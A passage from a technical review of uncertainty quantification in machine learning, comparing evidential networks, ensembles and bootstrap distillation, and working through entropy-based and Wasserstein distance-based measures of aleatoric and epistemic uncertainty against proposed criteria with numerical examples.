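| Outer, with penalty | Wider, but far from the reference | Growing much more slowly |
| Inner, no penalty | Wider in the example run, but far from the reference | Very different from one network to the next |
| Inner, with penalty | Also far from the reference | Much more similar |

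The closed form for the penalised outer log loss explains part of the mismatch. At λ = 0.01, the best Beta distribution has a concentration of 102 whether the network was trained on 100 labels or 1,000. Where the true probability is 0.5, that gives a standard deviation of 0.049. The predictions of retrained networks generally vary less as their training sets grow, so a fixed width could match their spread at one size at most.

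Jürgens and colleagues also measured the gap with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, a point mass at ½ and Beta(51, 51) are about 0.04 apart. They computed the distance at 100 values of x for each of six settings of λ from 0 to 0.5. The distance was relatively high whether or not there was training data nearby, and this pattern changed little when λ varied by orders of magnitude.

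The mismatch for inputs between 0 and 0.5 is stronger evidence than the mismatch beyond 0.5. Beyond 0.5, the reference distribution only reflects how ordinary networks happen to extrapolate, and it may not contain the true probability.

### More data, the same uncertainty

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, studied real images and a wider set of methods. They first showed that the reverse-divergence Prior Network, *Posterior Network*, the Natural Posterior Network and Belief Matching, a method based on variational inference, all use the same loss, despite their different names and motivations. This loss pulls the prediction for a labelled photograph towards a fixed Dirichlet whose parameter is 1 + 1/λ for the observed class and 1 for every other class. When labels vary, the best parameter for class k is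 1 + pₖ/λ, where pₖ is the true probability of the class.

This is the same closed form, with true probabilities in place of observed frequencies. Shen and colleagues bring Sensoy's method into the same framework by treating its squared error as the log loss of a normal distribution. Their version penalises all the evidence, including evidence for the observed label, which the original exempts. They also point out the error about the entropy of a point mass in the proofs of Bengs and colleagues (2022).

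Suppose there are ten classes and everyone would call a certain photograph a cat. Its aleatoric uncertainty is then zero. The formula gives these values at the minimum of the loss:

| λ | Concentration | Reported aleatoric uncertainty (average entropy) | Reported epistemic uncertainty (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.49 | 0.190 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.43 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.067 | 0.0038 |
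| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |

Both kinds of uncertainty depend on λ but not on the size of the training set. At λ = 0.1, a photograph with no ambiguity has an aleatoric value of nearly two thirds of the maximum, which is 2.30 for ten classes.

The trained networks behaved much as the formula predicts. Shen and colleagues trained them on data sets of increasing size and averaged the mutual information over test images. Accuracy improved with more data, but the mutual information hardly changed. Changing λ shifted the reported aleatoric uncertainty.

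Uncertainty doesn't always stay flat as the data grow. In Ni and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, it fell even though minimizing the loss didn't require it to.

### Right order, wrong amount

Papers from 2021 to 2023 nevertheless claimed that evidential methods were state of the art at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, resisting adversarial attacks and choosing which examples to label. Jürgens and colleagues, who list these claims, suggest that the methods did well because these tasks require only relative uncertainty.

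The usual score for out-of-distribution detection is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Suppose two familiar images have uncertainties of 0.02 and 0.04 and an unfamiliar one has 0.30. The AUROC is 1, and it stays 1 if all three are divided by 1,000, because their order doesn't change. A network's uncertainties can therefore be a thousand times too small and still get a perfect score.

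A hospital could use such a network if it only wants to send the most doubtful 5% of X-rays to a specialist. It could also estimate the error rate among the remaining X-rays by checking a sample of them, but that estimate holds only for X-rays like those in the sample. The hospital would need the actual amount of uncertainty to decide whether a new kind of X-ray is safe to leave to the network, or whether the uncertainty is large enough to justify paying for more labels.

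Tuning a network to rank inputs well by uncertainty can make the amounts of uncertainty it reports less accurate. Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 and tested how well they detected unfamiliar images from four collections. Smaller values of λ gave better detection. But the smallest value sets the target concentration to 10,010, as if people had labelled each photograph 10,000 times, when each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs has only one label.

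Ensembles can also misstate the amount of uncertainty. In the CIFAR-10H test by Johnson and colleagues, an ensemble greatly underestimated its own error. Good detection scores are therefore no evidence that a method, whether an ensemble or not, estimates the amount of uncertainty correctly.

### Comparisons with ensembles

Hofman and colleagues ran one of the broadest recent comparisons, testing more than 20 methods on three tasks: declining to predict on doubtful images, detecting unfamiliar images, and active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples people should label next. The score for the first task is the network's accuracy on the images it still classifies, averaged as it declines more and more images. Each number below is an average over three runs.

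| Method | ImageNet, declining | ImageNet, similar unfamiliar images | ImageNet, very different images | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, very different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Sensoy's method | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| *Posterior Network* | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
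| Density on features (DDU) | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |

Evidential networks are attractive mainly because they need little compute. On ImageNet, single networks took about 3 hours to train and ensembles about 25. But the ordinary network is also a single network, and it did better than both evidential methods in every column. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits of an ordinary network by one fitted constant, reached 0.803 on the very different ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, the gap between Sensoy's method and the ordinary network is small, and for the very different images it is no larger than the variation between runs.

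These results are limited evidence against the whole approach. The two evidential methods date from 2018 and 2020, and the comparison leaves out newer losses such as the one by Ni and colleagues, which beat an ensemble in their own tests. Hüllermeier co-wrote both the benchmark and several of the theoretical critiques. But Ni and colleagues, who had not written such critiques, also found that Sensoy's method did much worse than an ensemble at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers.

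Some of the worst scores probably come from failed training. On CIFAR-10, the Natural Posterior Network had an AUROC of 0.220 for detecting images very different from its training data, so it usually gave familiar images the higher uncertainty. It also scored 0.888 at declining doubtful images, against 0.993 for the ordinary network, so its predictions themselves may have been poor.

Active learning raises the same problem. The measure is the average test accuracy over the rounds of labelling, so it depends on how well the network learns as well as on which examples it selects. On CIFAR-10, the networks started with 1,000 labels and requested more over nine rounds:

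| Network and selection rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensoy's method, by its own uncertainty | 0.622 |
| Ordinary network, random choice | 0.794 |
| *Posterior Network*, by its own uncertainty | 0.795 |
| Ordinary network, smallest gap between its top two classes | 0.815 |
| Deep ensemble, by epistemic uncertainty | 0.843 |

The ensemble's lead comes mostly from its better predictions, since it matched the fourth row even with random selection. On a data set of handwritten letters with 26 classes, Sensoy's method averaged 0.177, compared with 0.934 for an ordinary network with random selection. Its network had barely learned the letters, so this result isn't a fair test of its uncertainty.

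Ensembles don't always help with this task either. On one artificial data set, every second-order method did worse than an ordinary network trained on randomly selected examples, which averaged 0.875. The ensemble averaged 0.783 with examples selected by epistemic uncertainty and 0.857 with examples selected by total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest that high aleatoric uncertainty marks the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful. In principle, epistemic uncertainty measures what the learner could learn from more data, so this result makes active learning a weaker test of epistemic uncertainty.

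### Do the scores measure density?

At the minimum of the penalised loss, every training photograph gets the same concentration. The loss therefore doesn't explain why unfamiliar photographs should get lower concentrations, unless the designers included such photographs in training. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the scores could act as density estimates in feature space. A network's features are the numbers it computes just before its output, and their density is high where many training examples have similar features. Jürgens and colleagues credit the observation to earlier work and say it needs more research.

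Shen and colleagues offer a related interpretation by comparing evidential networks with a detector by Liu and colleagues. The detector uses an ordinary classifier and defines an image's energy as minus the logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated logits. If those exponentials are Dirichlet parameters, their sum is the concentration c and the energy is −log c. A concentration of 12 gives an energy of −2.48, and a concentration of 1,000 gives −6.91. Liu's method trains the classifier to predict well while keeping the energy low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones. Evidential training with out-of-distribution images does almost the same thing, with 1/λ and the number of classes setting the two energy levels.

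On this view, the Dirichlet is a convenient way to train a detector, and its width has no statistical meaning. In Shen's comparison, changing the loss made little difference to the results.

Under either interpretation, the concentration is not literally a density. The earlier example had 1,000 photographs of one kind and ten of another. If the features spread equally widely within each kind, the densities would differ by a factor of 100, but the best concentration is the same for both. At best, then, a fully trained network shows whether an image lies near the training data, but not how much data is there.

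The benchmark indirectly tests whether a density would be a good score. DDU, short for Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, trains an ordinary network with some regularisation and then fits a density to its features. On CIFAR-10, it roughly matched the ensemble and outperformed Sensoy's method. On ImageNet, it beat the ordinary network on very different images but scored 0.681 on similar ones, compared with the ordinary network's 0.777. A new species of bird may have features close to those of the birds in the training set, and it would then get a high density, as a familiar bird would.

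*Posterior Network* also uses a density but fits it during training, and it did worst of the five methods in the table. Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage for methods that build in a density, and they report that the density models may perform poorly even with a moderate number of features. The quality of the density estimate evidently matters a lot. If evidential scores are density estimates, they are weaker than DDU's on these images. Comparing an evidential network's concentration with a separately fitted density, image by image, would test more directly whether the scores are density estimates.

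### Retraining on subsets

Shen and colleagues trace the failures to the use of a single set of weights. Many sets of weights can fit a small data set, and their predictions should agree more as the data grow. A method that keeps only one set cannot measure how much their predictions disagree, so its designers have to choose a target width themselves.

Their remedy is Bootstrap Distillation:

1. Draw several random subsets of the training data, without replacement within each subset.
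2. Train an ordinary network on each subset.
3. Train a single network to output a Dirichlet that fits the ordinary networks' predictions for each input.

The third step is the same as in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, where the disagreement came from random starting weights instead of different data. Using different data brings the spread closer to the reference distribution, which partly inspired the method.

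The spread of the frequencies across subsets depends on the size of the subsets. If a coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses, the frequency of heads in random subsets of five tosses has a standard deviation of 0.153, close to the 0.145 of the reference distribution for a coin with a 70% chance of heads. For subsets of nine tosses, the standard deviation is only 0.051. The paper describes the subsets as being the same size as the full data set, which can't be meant literally, since every subset would then contain all the data and the frequency of heads would not vary.

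In 2024 experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the uncertainty from Bootstrap Distillation fell as the training set grew. The method was also among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and wrong predictions. The distilled methods had their clearest lead on CIFAR-100. Most of the comparisons were with other evidential methods, but the results fit the more recent finding that ensembles do better than networks trained with an evidential loss.

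With distillation, prediction takes little compute, but training still takes a lot because all the networks must be trained on the subsets. Distillation also depends on those networks disagreeing about unfamiliar images. Shen and colleagues state this as an assumption, and training does not guarantee it.

### Using the spread as a rough signal

Some researchers accept the theoretical objections and use evidential outputs anyway. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* estimates how relevant each search result is from users' clicks. It treats the probability of a click as the probability that the user looks at the result's position multiplied by the probability that the result appeals to her (its relevance). A 12% click rate could come from factors of 0.3 and 0.4, or 0.6 and 0.2. The model outputs a Beta distribution for each factor. A network predicts the distribution for relevance from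 the result's features, so the model can also handle results that nobody has seen yet.

Most click models give a single estimate without indicating how reliable it is. An earlier Bayesian model expresses uncertainty, but it stores separate parameters for each document and can't handle new ones, so even a rough uncertainty signal may be useful. The experiments indicate that the new method captures epistemic uncertainty on unseen data, while a more standard way of training the same kind of model fails to learn meaningful distributions. This supports the training technique, but the loss still favours a point mass, so the widths of the predicted distributions remain a heuristic measure of uncertainty.

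Second-order networks are also used to classify nodes in graphs, such as papers in a citation network. Graph Posterior Networks pass evidence along the links, so that the prediction for a node can use evidence from its neighbours. Hofman and colleagues show two versions on a small artificial graph. One assigned high epistemic uncertainty near the boundaries between clusters, where data were sparse and where it made all its mistakes. The other spread its uncertainty more evenly over the nodes, which made it less useful for deciding when to decline a prediction.

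A Dirichlet needs a fixed list of classes, which a language model's free-text answers don't have, so Hofman and colleagues use methods such as semantic entropy for these models. The user asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten answers mean one thing and three mean another, the entropy is 0.611. This measures total uncertainty, which a separate technique, input clarification, splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The spread in answers comes from repeated sampling, so the method needs no second-order loss.

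## Entropy-based measures and the criteria set for them

To act on a second-order distribution Q, people usually reduce it to its total uncertainty and the aleatoric and epistemic parts of that total. These measures describe the Q that training produced and don't correct it if it is bad.

### The usual split

The most common measures use entropy:

- **Total uncertainty** is the entropy of the mean prediction.
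- **Aleatoric uncertainty** is the average entropy of the first-order distributions drawn from Q.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** is the first minus the second, which is the mutual information between the outcome and θ.

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the reasoning behind the second measure. If θ were known, there would be no epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of θ would measure the remaining randomness. Because θ is unknown, the measure is the average of this entropy over Q.

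Papers on these measures usually take logarithms to base 2, which gives a fair coin an entropy of 1 bit instead of 0.693. In bits, the three forecasters who all give heads a 50% chance come out as follows, with Ben's belief after ten tosses added:

| Belief | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora: the coin is fair | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Ben: uniform, no tosses | 1.000 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
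| Emil: two heads or two tails, even odds | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Ben after 7 heads in 10, Beta(8, 4) | 0.918 | 0.861 | 0.057 |

Mutual information also equals the average KL divergence from θ to the mean prediction, so it is how much a forecaster could expect to reduce her log loss by learning θ. Because it is symmetric, it is also how much she expects to learn about θ from one toss.

### Two lists of criteria

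*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) proposes six criteria for uncertainty measures and argues that the entropy-based ones fail several. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2024) revises the list and extends it to nine. Both lists number their criteria from A0, but the same label often refers to different criteria, and neither list is related to conditions A1 and A2 of Bengs and colleagues.

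| Criterion | Wimmer | Sale | Do the entropy measures meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure is ever negative | A0 | A0 | Yes |
| A point mass has no epistemic uncertainty | A1 | A2 | Yes |
| Among point masses, aleatoric uncertainty is highest for equal probabilities and zero for a certain outcome | – | A1 | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is highest for the uniform belief | A2 | – | No |
| Among beliefs with no aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty is highest for an even mixture of the certain outcomes | – | A2 | Yes |
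| Total uncertainty is highest for the uniform belief | A2 | A4 | Yes, with ties |
| Neither part exceeds the total | – | A3 | Yes |
| Spreading a belief out around the same mean raises epistemic uncertainty | A3 | A5 | Yes |
| The same spreading raises total uncertainty | A3 | – | Weak version only |
| Shifting a belief towards equal probabilities raises aleatoric and total uncertainty | A4 | – | Not always |
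| Shifting a belief without changing its spread leaves epistemic uncertainty the same | A5 | A6 | No |
| Total uncertainty about two questions is at most the sum of the totals for each | – | A7 | Yes |
| It equals that sum if the questions are independent | – | A8 | Yes |

The criteria about spreading and shifting towards equal probabilities each have a weak version, which allows the measure to stay the same, and a strict version, which doesn't. The last two criteria come from Shannon entropy and apply, for example, when a label records both which animal is in a photograph and whether it is indoors.

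Shifting a belief so that its mean moves closer to equal probabilities can lower its average entropy, even though a distribution nearer to equal probabilities usually has more entropy. Suppose a belief puts 90% of its weight on a heads probability of 0.44 and 10% on 0.99. Adding 0.005 to both values moves the mean from 0.495 to exactly ½, but the average entropy falls from 0.899 to 0.897 bits. Entropy drops steeply near 1, and this outweighs the small gain near the middle.

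*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) applies a version of these criteria to regression, where entropy fails even the first. The entropy of a continuous outcome can be negative, and it depends on the units. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres adds 6.6 bits to both total and aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information stays the same because the additions cancel.

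### Which belief is the most uncertain?

Wimmer and colleagues want the uniform belief to have the most epistemic uncertainty because people commonly use it to represent complete ignorance. They find it implausible that most of Ben's uncertainty before any tosses is aleatoric. They argue that Emil knows a good deal because he has ruled out all but two coins. In their view, mutual information measures conflict between the candidate probabilities rather than ignorance about them.

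Sale and colleagues disagree, and so do Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023). Schweighofer and colleagues consider a machine that lights up red or green when someone presses a button. They hold that epistemic uncertainty about the next light is highest when the machine always shows the same colour but nobody has tried it yet. For a prediction, it matters how much the candidates' predictions differ, even though a uniform belief leaves more candidates open.

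Both views describe something real, but only one fits the criteria. A mean-preserving spread adds noise to θ that averages zero for every starting value of θ. We can draw θ from Ben's uniform belief, toss a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and replace θ with 1 for heads or 0 for tails. The replacement averages θ for any starting value, so this is a mean-preserving spread. The new belief puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1, which is Emil's belief.

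The strict spread criterion therefore requires Emil to have more epistemic uncertainty than Ben, while Wimmer's A2 requires Ben to have at least as much as anyone, so no measure can satisfy both. Under the weak version, a measure can satisfy both only if it gives Emil and Ben equal epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues set the same two criteria for total uncertainty, so the conflict arises there too.

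Sale and colleagues' list avoids this. Their A2 compares Emil's belief only with others that contain no aleatoric uncertainty, but any belief can be spread out to the certain outcomes as just described. Together, A2 and the spread criterion therefore make the even mixture the most epistemically uncertain belief. Anyone who wants to rank the uniform belief highest instead has to give up the idea that more spread means more epistemic uncertainty.

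The lists agree that the uniform belief should get the maximum total uncertainty. Entropy meets this criterion only because Dora, Ben and Emil tie at the maximum of 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues object that a uniform belief from 0.45 to 0.85 gets a lower total than Emil's belief, although Emil's seems more informed. But the total depends only on the mean prediction, which is sensible if it is meant to measure uncertainty about the next toss.

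### The spread criterion and a mistaken claim

The preprint of the later paper, Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023), states that the entropy-based measures fail both the spread criterion and the location-shift criterion, and cites Wimmer and colleagues for the proof. The published version repeats this. For the spread criterion, the claim is wrong, and the proof that mutual information meets it is short:

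1. A mean-preserving spread leaves the mean prediction unchanged, so the total stays the same.
2. Entropy is strictly concave, so by Jensen's inequality, adding noise around each θ lowers the average entropy.
3. Mutual information is the total minus the average entropy, so it rises.

Mutual information strictly increases whenever the spread adds any noise. For example, a belief split evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 has a mutual information of 0.029 bits, and spreading it to 0.3 and 0.7 raises this to 0.119 bits.

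The mistake comes from Proposition 4 of Wimmer and colleagues. Their example moves from a belief split evenly between 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform belief. This isn't a mean-preserving spread, because the mean falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and mutual information moves in the right direction, rising from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. Their Proposition 1, that total uncertainty fails the strict version, is correct.

Sale and colleagues attribute the supposed problem to total and epistemic uncertainty both depending on Q only through its mean. This is true of total uncertainty but not of epistemic uncertainty, since Dora and Emil have the same mean but their mutual information differs by one bit. Toure and Stephens (2026) repeat the error in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, where they present their approximation to mutual information as better than the exact quantity because only the approximation meets the spread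 criterion.

### Does it matter where the belief lies?

Mutual information fails the location-shift criterion. If an even split between the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 is shifted to 0.8 and 1.0, the standard deviation stays at 0.1, but mutual information rises from 0.029 to 0.108 bits.

Wimmer and colleagues illustrate the failure with uniform beliefs from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85, for which they report 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Integrating the entropy directly gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the effect in their example is much smaller than reported. They also argue that if location matters at all, the belief centred on ½ should be more uncertain, but the aleatoric part measures how close θ is to ½.

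Log loss explains the difference. Someone who splits her belief evenly between probabilities of 0.8 and 1.0 reports 0.9. Her expected loss is then higher than if she had reported the true probability, by 0.152 bits if that probability is 1.0 and 0.064 bits if it is 0.8, or 0.108 bits on average. If she splits her belief evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, she reports 0.5, and the excess is 0.029 bits in either case. With the squared error (p − y)², the excess would be 0.01 in all four cases.

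A measure based on squared error meets the criteria, and one based on log loss does not. The curvature of squared error is constant, while that of log loss increases sharply as a probability approaches zero. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes measures of the first kind, based on variance and computed separately for each class. Alamri and colleagues derive the measures from the loss, which in their view leaves nothing to decide by criteria.

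Toure and Stephens defend the sensitivity to location. They approximate mutual information, in natural-log units, by

½ × Σₖ (variance of θₖ)/(mean of θₖ).

Dividing the variance by the mean gives rare classes more weight. If a class has a mean probability of 1%, its variance cannot exceed 0.0099, so a measure based on variance alone will hardly change however much the candidate predictions disagree about that class. The approximation correctly gives 0.029 bits for an even split between 0.4 and 0.6, but it gives 0.080 bits instead of 0.108 for an even split between 0.8 and 1.0. The proposed check for such errors would miss this one because it uses skewness, which is zero for any even split between two values.

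They tested the idea on nearly 40,000 photographs of retinas, graded for diabetic eye disease, with a network that passed the most doubtful cases to a doctor. Using the terms of the sum for the two grades that need treatment, they reduced their measure of risk by 35% compared with mutual information and by 56% compared with variance-based scores. This risk measure counts missed cases in exactly those two grades, which gives a score focused on them an advantage over a single number for all classes. The result therefore supports scoring classes separately more than it supports the weighting.

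Whether the sensitivity is a fault depends on the decision. Suppose an engine part's failure rate is either 0% or 2%, and a coin's chance of heads is either 49% or 51%, with the two values equally likely in each case. The spreads are equal, but the mutual information is about 0.010 bits for the part and 0.0003 bits for the coin. An engineer who must decide whether failure is possible at all has good reason to treat the part as much more uncertain. An insurer who bases a price on the mean is off by one percentage point in both cases, so the location-shift criterion makes sense for her.

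### Comparing candidates with each other

Schweighofer and colleagues instead criticise mutual information for comparing each candidate θ with the mean prediction, as if the mean were the truth. But the truth is one of the candidates, and the mean may not be. For example, Emil's mean prediction is ½, although he is certain that his coin isn't fair.

One proposal is to measure epistemic uncertainty as the average KL divergence from one candidate to another, with both drawn independently from Q. The aleatoric part stays the same, and the new total is the sum of the two parts. The new epistemic part equals the mutual information plus the average KL divergence from the mean prediction to the candidates, so it can't be smaller than the mutual information.

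| Belief | Mutual information | Average pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Dora, fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Even split, 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| Ben, uniform | 0.279 | 0.721 |
| Even split, 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.108 | infinite |
| Emil, 0 and 1 | 1.000 | infinite |

The infinite values occur because a forecaster who says that tails is impossible has an infinite log loss if the coin lands tails. Schweighofer and colleagues regard this as correct for Emil's belief. It is harder to defend in the row above, where one candidate gives tails only a 20% chance. The measure would be infinite even if the belief put a one-in-a-million weight on exactly 1.0 and the rest elsewhere. An ordinary network never outputs a probability of exactly zero, but one ensemble member that comes close can dominate the average.

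Sale and colleagues object that the new total is not highest for the uniform belief and has no upper limit, and they say nobody has shown whether the measure meets the spread and location-shift criteria. The table shows that it fails the location-shift criterion, since shifting the candidates from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 1.0 raises it from 0.058 to infinity. It meets the spread criterion because KL divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, so adding noise to both candidates cannot lower the average.

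On ImageNet, Schweighofer and colleagues compared how well the two epistemic measures separate familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones. With Monte Carlo dropout, the AUROC was 0.682 for mutual information and 0.720 for the new measure. With an ensemble of ten networks of different designs, the scores were 0.717 and 0.718. With the new measure, the same ensemble was slightly worse at recognising photographs chosen to fool classifiers (0.880 against 0.890). The choice of measure mattered least for the most varied ensemble. These scores measure only how well uncertainty ranks the photographs, not whether the amount of uncertainty is correct.

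### The case against adding the parts

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty should be the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. They argue that a learner with no data should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both are on the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves no aleatoric uncertainty, even though the outcome may well be as random as a fair coin flip. They suggest treating the difference as at most a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

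This argument assumes that the uniform belief has the most epistemic uncertainty, a criterion that conflicts with strict spreading. For Emil, the subtraction gives the right answer, because he knows that his coin has no randomness. For Ben, the entropy split gives 0.721 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, but that number is his average guess. The true value could be anything from 0 for a two-headed coin to 1 for a fair one. Calling 0.721 bits the randomness of the coin would be a mistake, whether or not the aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to the total.

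Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on 1% to 100% of CIFAR-10 and scaled each uncertainty measure to between 0 and 1. As the training data grew, the average estimate of aleatoric uncertainty on the test photographs fell from 0.71 to 0.05, although the photographs were no less ambiguous.

When trained on 1% of MNIST, an ensemble had a total uncertainty of 0.05, about two thirds of it aleatoric. A Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution over the weights of one trained network, had a total of 0.78, nearly all of it epistemic. The formulas were the same, so the difference comes from the predicted distributions and is not evidence against the measures.

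The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what counts as the prediction. Alamri and colleagues consider an ensemble that can be used either by picking one member at random or by averaging them all. If two members predict 40% and 60% heads, picking one gives 0.971 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.029 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Averaging them first gives a single prediction of 50%, with 1 bit of uncertainty that most people would call aleatoric. The total is the same, but the 0.029 bits from the members' disagreement have moved from epistemic to aleatoric.

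Wimmer and colleagues mention two possible solutions, which are to let total uncertainty be less than the sum of its parts or to measure the parts on different scales. Sale and colleagues require only that neither part exceed the total. They propose distance-based measures that, according to their Theorem 4.1, meet all nine of their criteria.

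## Distance-based measures

Sale and colleagues measure each kind of uncertainty in Q as the distance from Q to the nearest second-order distribution without it. For example, Q has high epistemic uncertainty if it would have to change a lot to have none. This requires a set of reference distributions for each kind of uncertainty and a distance between second-order distributions.

### What Q is compared with

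For total uncertainty, the reference set contains the point masses on a certain outcome. With a coin, these are full certainty that it has two heads and full certainty that it has two tails.

For aleatoric uncertainty, the set contains every second-order distribution that gives weight only to first-order distributions in which one outcome is certain. Emil's belief that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with even odds, is in the set. It would still be in the set with odds of nine to one, because either coin always lands the same way.

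For epistemic uncertainty, the set contains every point mass, wherever it lies on the simplex. Dora's belief that her coin is fair belongs here.

The point masses on certain outcomes belong to all three sets, so Q is at least as close to the nearest mixture, and to the nearest point mass of any kind, as it is to the nearest certain outcome. Neither part can therefore exceed the total, as criterion A3 requires.

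The distance is again the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. Sale and colleagues apply it on two levels. On the first level, probability moves between classes, and any two classes are a distance of 1 apart. Turning (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) means moving 0.2 from the first class to the other two, so the distance is 0.2. In general, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, known as the total variation distance. For a coin, it is the absolute difference between the two probabilities of heads.

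On the second level, the weight that Q gives each point of the simplex moves to other points. Each move is measured by the amount of weight multiplied by the first-level distance it travels.

The distance between two classes does not have to be 1. For grades of a disease, it could be smaller between neighbouring grades than between distant ones. Sale and colleagues allow this, but their formulas assume that all classes are equally far apart.

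### The three formulas

Suppose Q has to become a point mass on class k. All its weight must then move to one corner of the simplex. A point θ is 1 − θₖ away from that corner, so the average distance is 1 − mₖ, where mₖ is the mean probability of class k. The nearest corner belongs to the class with the highest mean:

total = 1 − maxₖ mₖ.

For aleatoric uncertainty, the target can be any mixture of corners, so each θ can move to its own nearest corner, at a cost of 1 − maxₖ θₖ. Whatever weight arrives at each corner defines the mixture. Therefore

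aleatoric = 1 − the average of maxₖ θₖ over Q.

For epistemic uncertainty, all the weight must move to a single point q, but q can be anywhere on the simplex:

epistemic = the minimum over q of the average of ½ Σₖ |θₖ − qₖ|.

For a coin, the best q is the median of Q, and the measure is the average distance from it.

| Belief | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora: the coin is fair | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
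| Ben: uniform, no tosses | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Emil: two heads or two tails, even odds | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Ben after 7 heads in 10, Beta(8, 4) | 0.333 | 0.317 | 0.106 |
| Anna after 5,000 heads in 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.496 | 0.004 |

In Ben's first row, the more likely side of the coin has an average probability of 0.75, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.25. The average distance of θ from ½ is also 0.25.

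The first two columns are error rates. The total is the error rate someone expects when guessing how the coin will land. The aleatoric part is the error rate she would expect if she could learn θ before guessing.

The parts don't have to add up to the total. For Beta(8, 4), they sum to 0.423, while the total is 0.333. For a belief with 60% of its weight on 0.4 and 40% on 0.65, the parts are 0.38 and 0.10, which sum to less than the total of 0.50. Because the measures aren't additive, they avoid Wimmer and colleagues' objection to additive measures, but the two parts can't be read as shares of the total.

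With K classes, each measure has a maximum of (K − 1)/K, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten. Multiplying each measure by K/(K − 1) puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 for any number of classes.

### Computing them for a Dirichlet

For the cat photograph's Dirichlet(9, 2, 1), with its concentration c of 12, the largest mean is 9/12, so the total is 0.25.

The aleatoric part has no simple closed form, so Sale and colleagues recommend drawing many first-order distributions from the Dirichlet and estimating it from the average of the largest probability in each. For this photograph the estimate is 0.249, almost the same as the total, because "cat" is nearly always the most likely class.

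Computing the epistemic part requires searching for the q that minimizes the average distance. Each class probability θₖ has a Beta(αₖ, c − αₖ) distribution, with cumulative distribution function Fₖ. Raising qₖ slightly changes the average distance at a rate that depends only on Fₖ(qₖ). At the best q, this rate must be the same for every class, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one class to another would reduce the average distance. So every qₖ must be at the same percentile of its own Beta distribution.

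1. Start with the medians, which are 0.764, 0.148 and 0.061. They add up to only 0.973.
2. Raise the percentile until the values add up to 1. This happens at about the 53.6th percentile, where q is roughly (0.775, 0.157, 0.067).
3. Insert q into the formula

½ Σₖ [(αₖ/c)(1 − 2Gₖ(qₖ)) + qₖ(2Fₖ(qₖ) − 1)],

where Gₖ is the same function as Fₖ for a Beta(αₖ + 1, c − αₖ). The result is 0.117.

The sum of the values always rises with the percentile, so a computer can find the right percentile by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. This takes at most 30 halvings, according to Sale and colleagues. The formula to implement is the one in the main text of their preprint, because the appendix of the published version gives the second Beta parameter as c instead of c − αₖ.

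### Two criteria that need a second look

According to Theorem 4.8 in the published version, these measures satisfy all nine criteria, but there are problems with this claim for two of them. The objections below come from working through the published formulas, not from a published correction.

Criterion A5 concerns spreading a belief out around the same mean. Suppose a belief is split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. Now add noise that moves each value up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, so that the belief is split evenly among 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The average distance from ½ was 0.3 before, and it is still

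(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4)/4 = 0.3.

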